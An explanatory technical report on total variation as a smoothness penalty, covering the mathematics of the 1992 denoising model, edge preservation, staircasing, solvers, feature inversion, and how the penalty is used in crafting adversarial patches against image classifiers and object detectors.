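# Total variation as a smoothness penalty on generated images, and its effect on adversarial examples

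## What total variation and adversarial examples are

Total variation (TV) measures how rough an image is by adding up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A photograph of a blank wall scores close to zero, and television static scores very high. Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced the measure to image processing in a 1992 paper on removing noise, which Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues call celebrated in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis* (2009). Programmers have since used it to smooth many kinds of computer-generated pictures, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The alterations often look like coloured static, and a penalty on total variation makes them smoother.

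### Total variation on a grid of pixels

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. On the scale used here, 0 is black and 1 is white, though many file formats use 0 to 255. A colour image has three grids, for red, green and blue, and the total variation sum usually covers all three.

Write $x_{i,j}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Two formulas for total variation are standard. One adds up the absolute vertical and horizontal differences:

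$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\Big)$$

The other squares the two differences at each pixel, adds them, takes the square root, and only then sums over the image:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

Pixels in the last row have no neighbour below and pixels in the last column have none to the right, so the missing differences count as zero. *Generalized TV–ℓp Structured Priors for Bayesian T1 Mapping* (2026) credits the square-root formula to the 1992 paper and the absolute-difference formula to Esedoglu and Osher in 2004.

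A small example shows what the first formula rewards. Here are two 4 by 4 images, each with eight black and eight white pixels:

```
0 0 1 1        0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1        1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1        0 1 0 1
0 0 1 1        1 0 1 0
```

Each row of the left image has one jump, from black to white in the middle, and the columns have none, so its total variation is 4. In the checkerboard every pixel differs from every neighbour, and there are 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs, so the total is 24. Both images have the same number of white pixels, so the sixfold difference comes only from how the pixels are arranged. (The square-root formula gives 4 and about 18.7.) An image of a single colour scores zero under either formula.

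The two formulas give different values at slanted edges. Where brightness changes by an amount $a$ both downwards and to the right, the first gives $2a$ and the second $\sqrt{2}\,a$. Ray (2026) works this out for geophysical images in *Extending Occam's inversion with lasso fusion, overcomplete dictionaries, and isotropic total variation*. The first formula therefore favours boundaries that run along the rows and columns of the grid, which Ray considers a defect. Makers of adversarial examples use both formulas. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on attacking traffic-sign recognition, uses the one with absolute differences, while *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), on attacking face recognition, uses the one with the square root.

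### Adding a penalty to an objective

Total variation on its own is only a score. To make an image smooth, a programmer puts the score into an objective, the quantity that an optimiser makes as small as it can:

$$\text{objective}=\text{main loss}+\lambda\times\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The main loss falls as the image better serves its purpose. In noise removal, it is the distance between the cleaned image and the noisy original. In an attack, it might be the model's confidence in the correct answer. The second term is the TV penalty, and its weight $\lambda$ sets how much roughness counts relative to the main loss.

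Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkerboard above has a main loss of 1 and the half-and-half image has a main loss of 3. At a TV weight of 0.05, their objectives are 2.2 and 3.2, so the checkerboard has the lower (better) objective despite being rougher. At a weight of 0.2, they are 5.8 and 3.8, so the smoother image has the lower objective despite its higher main loss. The two objectives are equal at a weight of 0.1. An objective can also have more than two terms. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on roadside cameras that detect pedestrians, sums a detection term, a term for consecutive frames and a TV term, each with its own weight.

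The optimiser usually works by gradient descent. It computes, for every pixel, how much the objective would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. If $u_n$ is the image after $n$ steps, $h$ the step size and $\nabla F$ the list of slopes, the rule is

$$u_{n+1}=u_n-h\,\nabla F(u_n)$$

A white pixel in the interior of the checkerboard has four black neighbours, so lowering it from 1 to 0.9 shrinks four differences by 0.1 each and cuts the total variation by 0.4. The optimiser will darken the pixel unless doing so raises the main loss by more than $0.4\lambda$. The penalty therefore removes specks that contribute little to the attack but can leave those that matter to it.

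Neither formula has a well-defined slope where neighbouring pixels are equal, so Chambolle and colleagues add a tiny constant under the square root. They also advise against plain gradient descent for noise removal, because faster methods exist. Those methods rely on the objective being convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, and an objective that contains a neural network is generally not convex. Attackers mostly use variants of gradient descent. *AdvSerial* runs 1,500 passes of one called Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel.

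The raw weights in two papers can be compared only if their formulas and image sizes match. *InfraPatch* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, divides the horizontal and vertical sums by the number of pairs in each. On the 4 by 4 images, this gives scores of 1/3 and 2 instead of 4 and 24. The second score is still six times the first, but both are twelve times smaller, so the weight has to be twelve times larger to have the same effect. For a square patch 300 pixels wide, the factor is close to 90,000.

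### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adding a hardly perceptible pattern to an image could make an image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture, mislabel it. They obtained the pattern by maximising the network's prediction error. The same pattern could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. The added pattern is called a perturbation, and the changed image is called an adversarial example.

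Early attacks made perturbations hard to see by keeping them small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states the usual condition that the distance between the original and altered images, treated as lists of numbers, must be very small. This distance does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Brightening half the pixels of a 4 by 4 image by 0.01 and darkening the other half by 0.01 gives the same distance whether the changes form a checkerboard or two solid blocks, but the total variation of the perturbation is 0.48 for the checkerboard and 0.08 for the blocks. Limits on size and penalties on roughness therefore control different properties, and an attacker may use either or both.

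The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. The attacker can compute the slopes that gradient descent needs directly from the model, and a TV penalty is one more term in the objective. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A common workaround is to build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and hope that the result also works on the real target. The TV penalty works the same way in the attack on the substitute.

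Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong answer, such as identifying someone as a specific other person. Attacks on object detectors, which draw boxes around the people or cars in a scene, often try to make the detector miss an object.

In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image file itself, while a physical attack places the perturbation in the scene that a camera captures. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) breaks a physical attack into steps: the attacker designs the perturbation on a computer and manufactures it, a camera captures it, and the resulting image goes to the model. Lighting, angle and the camera's resolution can all weaken the pattern in the captured image, and a change too faint for the camera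 to register has no effect, so physical perturbations are usually strong and visible. An early example was a printed pair of eyeglass frames that misled face recognition.

The most common physical form of adversarial example is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues made patches that work in almost any scene, so the attacker does not need to know in advance what else the camera will see. When they put a sticker of their "toaster" patch on a table, the classifier identified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. Although people can see a patch, an attacker can still try to make it look like something ordinary.

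### Attack strength and realism

Attack strength is how reliably an adversarial example causes the intended error. For a classifier, it is usually measured by the success rate, which is the share of originally correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack (or, in a targeted attack, the share that receives the chosen label). Some papers report the drop in accuracy instead, which can differ from the success rate. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack leaves 27 of those correct, the success rate is 70% but accuracy has fallen by 63 points.

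Detectors are harder to attack and to score than classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per picture, while a detector gives many boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence. To decide whether a box has found an object, researchers divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and usually require at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match an object, and recall is the share of objects that some box matches. Both change with the minimum confidence required to report a box. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this minimum varies, and mAP is the mean of average precision over object types. A large fall in mAP is the standard sign of a strong attack.

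Mean average precision (mAP) can mislead. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch breaks the box around a pedestrian into several fragments. No fragment overlaps the true box enough to count as a match, so precision and recall collapse and mAP drops to nearly zero. But the detector has still reported something where the pedestrian stands, and a self-driving car would still brake. The ordinary success rate for attacks on detectors has the same fault because it uses the same matching rule. Cao and colleagues propose counting a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. This is a stricter test for each pedestrian, but a more lenient one for each image, since hiding one person in a crowd makes the whole image a success. Other researchers report the share of missed objects alongside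 mAP. That share reached 41% in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns radar images.

How often a physical attack succeeds also depends on the camera's position. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, rebuilt real scenes as 3D computer models and viewed fixed patches from many positions. Patches that succeeded from the view their makers had chosen often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. The usual shortcut is to paste a patch into a photograph and distort the patch to imitate a change of angle. This method sometimes predicted high success at close, slanted views where the printed patch almost never worked.

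Realism is the degree to which people take an altered image or object for an ordinary one. Wei and colleagues use the related term "stealthiness", meaning that observers do not easily notice the attack, and describe a trade-off in which larger changes fool the model more reliably but are easier for people to notice. Only people can judge whether something looks ordinary, and total variation, which is calculated from pixels, does not always match their judgment. For example, a photograph of gravel has high total variation but looks ordinary.

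Attackers penalise roughness in the hope that a pattern will look less like noise and will survive printing and photographing, since printers and cameras blur fine detail. But the penalty also discourages some of the patterns that would fool the model best. *From Pixels to Reality* includes a version without the penalty because its patches appear on a phone screen, where smoothness matters less than having more patterns to choose from. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), however, a moderate weight on the penalty made the attack stronger than no penalty, while a very large one reduced the patch to nearly a single colour. It is also unclear whether smoothness is what makes a pattern work in the physical world. *InfraPatch* uses the penalty but does not count it as evidence that a patch would work outside the computer. Yuan and Zhang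 found that the penalty mainly affected how smooth a patch was, whereas training the patch on realistic changes of viewpoint widened the range of positions from which it worked.

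## The 1992 denoising model and why it keeps edges

### The noise problem and the constrained form

Cameras and transmission lines add random errors to the brightness of each pixel. Rudin, Osher and Fatemi (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, wrote the recorded image as

$$g=u+n$$

where $u$ is the clean image and $n$ is the noise. They assumed that the noise averages zero and has a known standard deviation $\sigma$. Many different images fit those two facts, so a denoising method needs a further rule for choosing one of them.

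Most earlier methods chose the image with the smallest sum of squared derivatives, because squares lead to linear equations, which are easy to solve. In the version that Rudin and colleagues took as their starting point, Phillips and Twomey had penalised squared second derivatives. Rudin and colleagues found the results disappointing. They kept the constraints and replaced the squares with total variation:

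$$\text{minimise}\int\sqrt{u_x^2+u_y^2}\;dx\,dy\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int u=\int g,\qquad \tfrac12\int(u-g)^2=\sigma^2$$

Here $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the slopes of brightness across and down the image, and the integrals are the continuous counterpart of sums over pixels. The first constraint keeps the average brightness unchanged. The second requires the part removed from the image to be as strong as the noise. Without it the answer would be a blank image, which has zero total variation. (Later authors usually drop the factor of one half, which only rescales $\sigma$.)

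Part of the case for total variation came from fluid dynamics, where researchers already used it to compute shock waves, which are sharp jumps like the edges in an image. The rest was that, with the same constraints, the total variation result looked better on a screen than the squared one, though Rudin and colleagues conceded that this "may be at least partly psychological".

They tested their method on standard pictures with artificial noise added and compared it with the Wiener filter, a classical linear method. The noise was as strong as the signal in a resolution chart and a picture of an airplane in the desert, and a quarter as strong in a picture of a tank. The Wiener filter left background noise and ripples, while total variation gave much clearer edges. On a small image of bars, the remaining error was zero inside the bars and zero again a few pixels outside them. The paper shows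 these results in pictures and plots but gives no error scores, so the better evidence that the method keeps edges is mathematical.

### The weighted form and the most probable image

A constrained problem can usually be rewritten as a penalty problem. Chan, Esedoglu and colleagues (2004), in *Recent Developments in Total Variation Image Restoration*, report that the 1992 problem is equivalent, under some additional assumptions, to minimising

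$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(u)+\sum_{i,j}(u_{i,j}-g_{i,j})^2$$

This is the form used in the previous section, with squared error as the main loss. Each noise level corresponds to a weight $\lambda$ at which the solution differs from the noisy image by the required amount. Someone who knows the noise level can search for that weight, or otherwise try several and look at the results. Many papers multiply the squared error by a constant instead, so a larger constant means less smoothing. In this report, the weight always multiplies total variation, and results from those papers are converted to match.

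The weighted form also has a probabilistic interpretation. An image prior is a rule for how probable each image is before any other evidence is used. Suppose the prior probability of an image $u$ is proportional to $e^{-\mu\,\mathrm{TV}(u)}$, where $\mu$ is positive. The half-and-half image and the checkerboard in the previous section have total variations of 4 and 24. With $\mu=0.5$, the first is about 22,000 times as probable as the second under this prior, since $e^{0.5\times 20}\approx 22{,}000$.

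If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of recording $g$ when the clean image is $u$ is proportional to $e^{-\sum(u-g)^2/2\sigma^2}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior to give the probability of $u$ once $g$ is known. The most probable image has the largest product, or equivalently the smallest negative logarithm:

$$\mu\,\mathrm{TV}(u)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i,j}(u_{i,j}-g_{i,j})^2$$

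Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the weighted form with $\lambda=2\mu\sigma^2$, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise requires four times the weight. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, derives the same relation with the constant on the other term. Other kinds of noise change the second term. For example, Laplace noise, which has more frequent large errors, leads to a sum of absolute errors.

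This reading explains where the two terms come from, but the most probable image may not be a typical one. Chambolle and colleagues give the example of a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.05, although only a tenth of the probability lies below 0.1 and the average is 0.5. They suggest that averaging over all plausible images might make more sense, but the calculation is hardly feasible. The prior is also a crude description of photographs, since its most probable images are blank.

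### Squared and absolute differences

The choice between squared and absolute differences decides what happens at an edge. Suppose that brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, either in a single jump or in several equal steps:

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
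| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Spreading the rise over four steps cuts the squared penalty by three quarters, so an optimiser using that penalty will blur the edge unless the main loss prevents it. The total variation is 1 in every row of the table, because when values only rise, their total variation equals the height of the rise. Blurring an edge therefore does not reduce this penalty. Total variation does not favour sharp edges over gentle slopes either, so the result depends on the main loss, which is lowest for a sharp edge where the noisy image has one.

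In a continuous image the squared penalty rules out edges altogether. A rise of height 1 over a width $w$ has slope $1/w$, so its squared cost is $w\times(1/w)^2=1/w$, which grows without limit as the width shrinks to zero. Chambolle and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy white square on a dark background. A penalty on squared slopes removes the noise but blurs the sides of the square. A penalty on the squared brightness of each pixel does no smoothing at all, because it multiplies every pixel by the same factor. (Exponents between 1 and 2 give results in between.)

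Earlier researchers had found other ways to keep edges. In the 1980s, Geman and Geman added a switch between each pair of neighbouring pixels that turned off the squared penalty at an edge, with a fixed penalty for each switch used. Mumford and Shah later penalised the total length of the edges. These objectives are not convex, so, as Chambolle and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether a solution is the best one except in a few special cases. Total variation keeps edges with a convex objective, and the denoising problem has exactly one best image.

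### A single edge worked through

Chambolle and colleagues solve the problem exactly for one clean edge. The input $g$ is a line of length 1 with brightness 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half. The task is to find the $u$ that minimises

$$\lambda\int_0^1|u'(t)|\,dt+\int_0^1(u(t)-g(t))^2\,dt$$

The solution's brightness stays between 0 and 1, because clipping it to that range would reduce both terms. The problem also does not change if we swap both left with right and black with white. The solution must have the same symmetry, because otherwise averaging it with its swapped version would lower the objective. Its lowest value is therefore some number $m$ between 0 and 1/2, and its highest is $1-m$.

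Brightness has to travel from $m$ to $1-m$, so the total variation is at least $1-2m$. Every point is at least $m$ away from the input, so the squared error is at least $m^2$. The objective therefore cannot be lower than

$$\lambda(1-2m)+m^2$$

If the weight $\lambda$ is below 1/2, this bound is smallest at $m=\lambda$. A single jump in the middle, from $\lambda$ to $1-\lambda$, reaches that minimum, so it is the solution. If $\lambda$ is 1/2 or more, the bound is smallest at $m=1/2$, and the solution is a uniform grey of 1/2.

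With a weight of 0.1, the output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the same place as the input. The edge is as sharp as before, but its contrast has fallen from 1 to 0.8. The objective is $0.1\times0.8+0.01=0.09$, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged input. Replacing the jump with a ramp over the middle fifth of the line would leave the total variation at 0.8 but raise the squared error from 0.01 to about 0.029. A squared-slope penalty with the same weight instead gives a smooth curve that rises from about 0.20 at the left end to 0.80 at the right.

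The example also shows how the constrained and weighted forms match. The solution's squared error is $\lambda^2$, so constraining it to equal 0.01 is equivalent to setting the weight to 0.1.

Contrast falls at any positive weight. Chan and colleagues explain that lowering a feature's contrast by a small amount $h$ reduces total variation in proportion to $h$, while the squared error rises only in proportion to $h^2$. For small enough $h$, the reduction in the penalty always exceeds the increase in error. The loss of contrast comes from pairing total variation with squared error. Replacing squared error with absolute error leaves the step unchanged at any weight below 1/2.

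For two-dimensional images, Chambolle and colleagues prove that the denoised image has jumps only where the input had them, apart from a negligible set of points. Denoising can weaken or remove an edge, but cannot create or move one. *Inclusion and estimates for the jumps of minimizers in variational denoising* (Chambolle and Łasica, 2023) extends the result to a much wider family of penalties and to colour images, and estimates how large the remaining jumps can be. Both results compare the output with the noisy input rather than the clean image, so a jump created by noise can survive.

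### The gradient of total variation

Most programs that use a TV penalty follow the slopes of the objective, as the previous section described, instead of solving the problem exactly. With the absolute-difference formula, the slope of total variation at a pixel is the number of neighbours darker than the pixel minus the number brighter than it. A speck brighter than all four neighbours has a slope of 4, whether it stands out by 0.01 or by 0.9. On an even ramp, the darker and brighter neighbours cancel, so the slope is zero and the penalty does not change the pixel.

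The slope of a squared penalty is proportional to the difference between neighboring pixels, so the penalty acts a hundred times as strongly on a difference of 1 as on a difference of 0.01. This means it smooths strong edges more forcefully than faint noise. Total variation acts equally strongly on both because its slope doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

For the square-root formula in a continuous image, the gradient is

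$$-\,\mathrm{div}\!\left(\frac{\nabla u}{|\nabla u|}\right)$$

where $\nabla u$ is the pair of slopes at a point and $\mathrm{div}$ measures how much a field of arrows spreads out. Dividing $\nabla u$ by its own length discards the steepness and keeps only the direction. Rudin and colleagues describe the effect geometrically. A step down this gradient moves each contour line of the image at a speed equal to its curvature divided by the steepness there. Straight edges stay where they are, while small round blobs shrink quickly, especially faint ones.

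Where neighbouring pixels are equal, this formula divides zero by zero, so the slope is undefined. With absolute differences, the graph of $|d|$ is a V, with slope $-1$ to the left of zero, $+1$ to the right, and no single slope at zero. Mathematicians allow every value from $-1$ to $1$ as the slope at zero and call these values subgradients.

The sharp point at zero in the V-shaped graph of the absolute value also makes total variation produce perfectly flat areas. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have noisy values $p<q$, and we choose new values $a$ and $b$ that minimise $\lambda|a-b|+(a-p)^2+(b-q)^2$. If $q-p$ is larger than $\lambda$, each value moves $\lambda/2$ towards the other. Otherwise both become the average of $p$ and $q$. With $\lambda=0.1$, values of 0.50 and 0.56 both become 0.53, while 0.10 and 0.90 become 0.15 and 0.85. The small difference disappears, and the large one shrinks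 from 0.8 to 0.7. A squared penalty with the same weight would divide both differences by 1.2, which leaves some of the noise and shrinks the edge more.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ that programmers add under the square root, as in the previous section, rounds off the point of the V. It replaces $|d|$ with $\sqrt{d^2+\varepsilon^2}$, whose slope is $d/\sqrt{d^2+\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the slope is 0.995 at a difference of 0.1, almost the original slope of 1, but only about 0.1 at a difference of 0.001. Very small differences therefore shrink without vanishing completely. A smaller constant stays closer to true total variation, but Chambolle and colleagues show that gradient descent must then take proportionally smaller steps. Getreuer describes a version of the 1992 algorithm that treats zero divided by zero as zero.

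### Perimeter, contrast and small detail

The total variation of a flat shape on a flat background is its perimeter times its contrast. Neighbouring pixels within the shape or within the background match, so they add nothing. Each pair of neighbours that straddles the boundary adds the contrast. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels on black has 40 such pairs, so its total variation is 40. For a grey square with half the contrast, it is 20. A white line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide has the same area as the white square, but its perimeter, and therefore its total variation, is 202.

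Any other image can be treated as a stack of flat shapes, one for each brightness level. At each level, a contour separates the brighter parts from the darker ones, and total variation is the sum of the contour lengths over all levels. Mathematicians call this the co-area formula.

Thin and small features have a lot of perimeter for their area, so they fade first. Suppose that a white shape with perimeter $P$ and area $A$ lies on a large black background, and that only its brightness $c$ can change. The objective is

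$$\lambda Pc+A(1-c)^2$$

which is smallest when the loss of contrast, $1-c$, equals $\lambda P/2A$. At a weight of 0.5, the 10 by 10 square loses a tenth of its contrast and the line loses half.

For a disc of radius $R$, the formula gives a loss of $\lambda/R$. This is also the exact solution when the whole image is free to change, a result Chan and colleagues credit to Strong and Chan. At a weight of $\lambda = 2$ pixels, a disc of radius 40 keeps 95% of its contrast, a disc of radius 4 keeps half, and a disc of radius 2 or less disappears. The weight therefore sets both the amount of smoothing and the size at which discs disappear.

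The model preserves the shape of a disc but changes many other shapes. Cutting a small triangle of height $h$ off the corner of a rectangle shortens the perimeter in proportion to $h$ but adds squared error only in proportion to $h^2$, so the model rounds the corners. Chambolle and colleagues calculate that a white square becomes dimmer and its corners become rounded. These results use the square-root formula. According to Chan and colleagues, using absolute differences instead preserves the shape of a square aligned with the grid, which becomes dimmer but keeps its corners.

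In an attack, the main loss is the model's response rather than the squared error, so the formulas for lost contrast do not apply. The penalty on perimeter still applies because it depends only on total variation, which is why the checkerboard perturbation in the previous section scored higher than the two solid blocks.

### Staircases and lost texture

The method's best-known defect is the staircase effect. Smooth gradients, such as the shading on a cheek or in the sky, come out as flat patches with visible steps between them.

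A row of four pixels shows how a step forms. Suppose the brightness should rise steadily, but noise has turned it into 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6. At a weight of 0.1, the solution is 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.55. The penalty has removed the dip by making the two middle pixels equal. It does not turn the row into a steady climb, because a flat stretch followed by a jump has the same penalty as a steady climb between the same end values. Chambolle and colleagues show that in one dimension the solution at each point either equals the input or is part of a flat stretch. Any input that goes both up and down must therefore produce some flat stretches. In two dimensions, *Some remarks on the staircasing phenomenon in total-variation based image denoising* (2014) proves that the denoised image reaches its highest value over a whole region rather than at a single point.

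Even extremely weak noise can set off the effect. In *A higher order model for image restoration*, Dal Maso, Fonseca and colleagues (2007) study a ramp that rises evenly from 0 to 1. They add noise that changes no value by more than $1/n$ and turns the ramp into a staircase of $n$ tiny steps. For any weight below 1/4 and a large enough $n$, the denoised image keeps the staircase exactly, except near the two ends, where it is flat. At a weight of 0.01, the steps survive over roughly the middle 80% of the ramp. Without the noise, that stretch would have stayed smooth after denoising. The theorem that denoising creates no new edges still holds because the steps were already in the noisy input, but the result has edges that the clean image lacks.

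Several remedies add a term that penalizes a staircase more than a ramp. Chan, Marquina and Mulet proposed a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. These are zero on a straight ramp and large at every step of a staircase. Dal Maso and colleagues prove in one dimension that this term prevents the staircase effect when the clean signal is smooth. *Staircasing reduction model applied to total variation based image reconstruction* (Wei and Xu, 2009) uses a penalty that behaves like squared differences where the image is nearly flat and like total variation at strong edges. On a blurred and noisy test image, ordinary total variation raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 4.2 to 13.7 decibels, and the new method raised it to 14.1. An older method of the same kind reached 14.4 but recovered curved edges less well. Although the staircase effect is easy to see, it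 made little difference to the score in this test.

Loss of texture is harder to repair. Fabric, grass and hair consist of small features with a lot of perimeter for their area, so the penalty flattens them much as it flattens noise. In a large checkerboard of single pixels, each white pixel has four black neighbours, and the contrast falls from 1 to $1-4\lambda$. At a weight of 0.1, the checkerboard keeps 60% of its contrast, while a solid white square of 10 by 10 pixels keeps 98%. At a weight of 0.25, the checkerboard turns a uniform grey. Using the method to clean images that an attacker has altered causes the same loss of texture.

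Rudin and colleagues expected that more information about the noise and the image would bring back more detail. A later method by Osher and others adds what denoising removed back to the input, denoises again, and repeats this several times. Chan and colleagues report that this recovers a clean white disc at full contrast after a finite number of rounds. On a noisy image, the process has to stop in time because the result eventually returns to the noisy input.

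### Solving the problem

Rudin and colleagues started from an image that met the constraints and used gradient descent to gradually reduce its total variation. At each step they recalculated the multiplier on the squared error to keep the image at the required distance from the noisy one. Later algorithms are faster, but they eventually produce the same image because the weighted problem has only one solution.

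One family of methods solves the dual problem, which replaces the unknown image with a field of arrows, one per pixel, none longer than 1. The objective is then smooth, and the only complication is shortening any arrow that grows longer than 1. The basic version's error falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. Chambolle and colleagues recommend accelerated versions, whose error falls in proportion to $1/k^2$.

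Split Bregman, which Getreuer implements, keeps a separate copy of the differences between neighbouring pixels and alternates between two easy steps. The first shrinks every difference in the copy by a fixed amount, setting those smaller than that amount to zero. The second solves a linear problem to find the image that best fits both the noisy input and the shrunken differences. A running correction brings the copy and the image into agreement. Graph cuts also work for the absolute-difference formula. They treat the pixels as a network and divide it by cutting the links with the smallest total weight.

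## Total variation in feature inversion and image transformation networks

In denoising, every pixel has a recorded value, and the TV penalty only corrects it. Researchers later applied the penalty to problems with no recorded image, where the only target is a neural network's response.

### Feature inversion

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called a code. Feature inversion starts from a code alone and searches for an image that would produce it. Many different images can share a code, so the total variation penalty influences the result much more than it does in denoising.

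Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used inversion to find out how much of a picture survives at each layer. If $\Phi(x)$ is the code of an image $x$ and $\Phi_0$ is the code to match, they minimise

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda_\alpha\sum_i |x_i|^6+\lambda R(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two codes. Dividing it by the squared size of $\Phi_0$ keeps it between about 0 and 1 near the solution. The second term sums the sixth powers of the pixel values. These powers are small for ordinary values and grow very quickly beyond them, so the term keeps the brightness in range. The third term, $R$, penalises roughness. The constant $\sigma$ scales the image up to the brightness range the network was built for.

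The search starts from random noise, so the optimiser's only information about the original picture is the code. Each step of gradient descent uses a running average of recent gradients. After a few hundred steps, the step size drops to a tenth of its previous value, and the search continues until the image stops changing.

Ideally, the search would cover only natural images, meaning pictures a camera could take, but nobody has an exact description of that set, so Mahendran and Vedaldi use total variation as a stand-in. A network trained to name objects discards many details that don't affect the name, and the penalty makes the image smooth where those details are missing.

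They first tried the method on HOG, an older hand-designed code that records the directions of edges. Over 100 photographs, the average error was 28%, against 66% for HOGgle, an earlier inversion program. (An error of 100% would mean the reconstruction's code was as far from the original's as a different photograph's code would be.) HOGgle's developers had also tried direct optimisation and found it no better than their program. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore credit their improvement to the choice of penalty and to computing the slopes exactly.

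### The exponent beta

The roughness term has an adjustable exponent, $\beta$:

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

This is the square-root formula for total variation when $\beta=1$ and a sum of squared differences, without the root, when $\beta=2$.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta=1$ left the reconstructions covered in spikes, which are isolated points much brighter or darker than their surroundings. Subsampling causes these spikes. Many layers compute their output only at every second or fourth position, or keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the code strongly constrains some points in the image but barely constrains the pixels between them.

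Suppose a code requires one pixel to be white and some pixels a few steps away to be black. The optimiser could put a single white pixel on a black background, or soften the transition by raising the four direct neighbours to 0.25.

| Image | Penalty with $\beta=1$ | Penalty with $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single white pixel | 3.4 | 4 |
| White pixel with four neighbours at 0.25 | 4.7 | 3 |

With $\beta=1$, a single bright pixel has a lower penalty than a larger patch of the same brightness, because total variation grows with perimeter. In denoising, the optimiser can reduce the penalty by lowering a speck to the level of its surroundings, which removes it. In inversion, matching the feature code keeps the speck bright, so the optimiser shrinks its area instead.

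With $\beta=2$, the softened version has the lower penalty. This removes the spikes but also the sharp edges, as in denoising, and Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the result as washed out. Photographs have many nearly flat areas and a few abrupt changes, so an exponent below 1 would match their statistics better, but it makes the spikes worse.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, compared exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2. Both 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but gave blurrier images than 1. They kept 2 as their standard setting, and acknowledged in a footnote that the "TV norm" of their first paper is a quadratic norm at that value. The inversions that made total variation popular among neural network researchers were therefore mostly made with a penalty on squared differences, the kind that Rudin and colleagues had rejected in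 1992. When a later paper cites this work for "total variation", readers can tell which penalty it used only by checking the exponent.

### Choosing the weight

To find a reasonable starting weight, Mahendran and Vedaldi aim for a penalty of about 1, so that it is comparable with the first term of the objective. They assume that pixel values run from $-B$ to $B$, with $B=128$ in most programs, and that neighbouring pixels typically differ by a small fraction $a$ of $B$, such as 1%. On the scaled-down image $x$, a typical difference is then $aB/\sigma$. Adding up its power $\beta$ over an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and taking the reciprocal gives

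$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sigma^\beta}{HW(aB)^\beta}$$

They then tried weights of 0.5, 5 and 50 on all 20 layers of a network similar to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The table gives the average error over 100 photographs for four of the layers and the weight they chose for each.

| Layer | Error at 0.5 | Error at 5 | Error at 50 | Chosen weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
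| 9 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| 15 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 50 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

They used a total variation weight of 0.5 for layers 1 to 6, 5 for layers 7 to 12 and 50 for the rest. In each of the last eight layers, a weight of 50 gave a larger error than 0.5. They chose the weights by eye rather than by lowest error, accepting a worse match to the code because the images were easier to recognise. The last layer outputs only 1,000 numbers for an image of about 155,000, so most of what the viewer sees there depends on the penalty.

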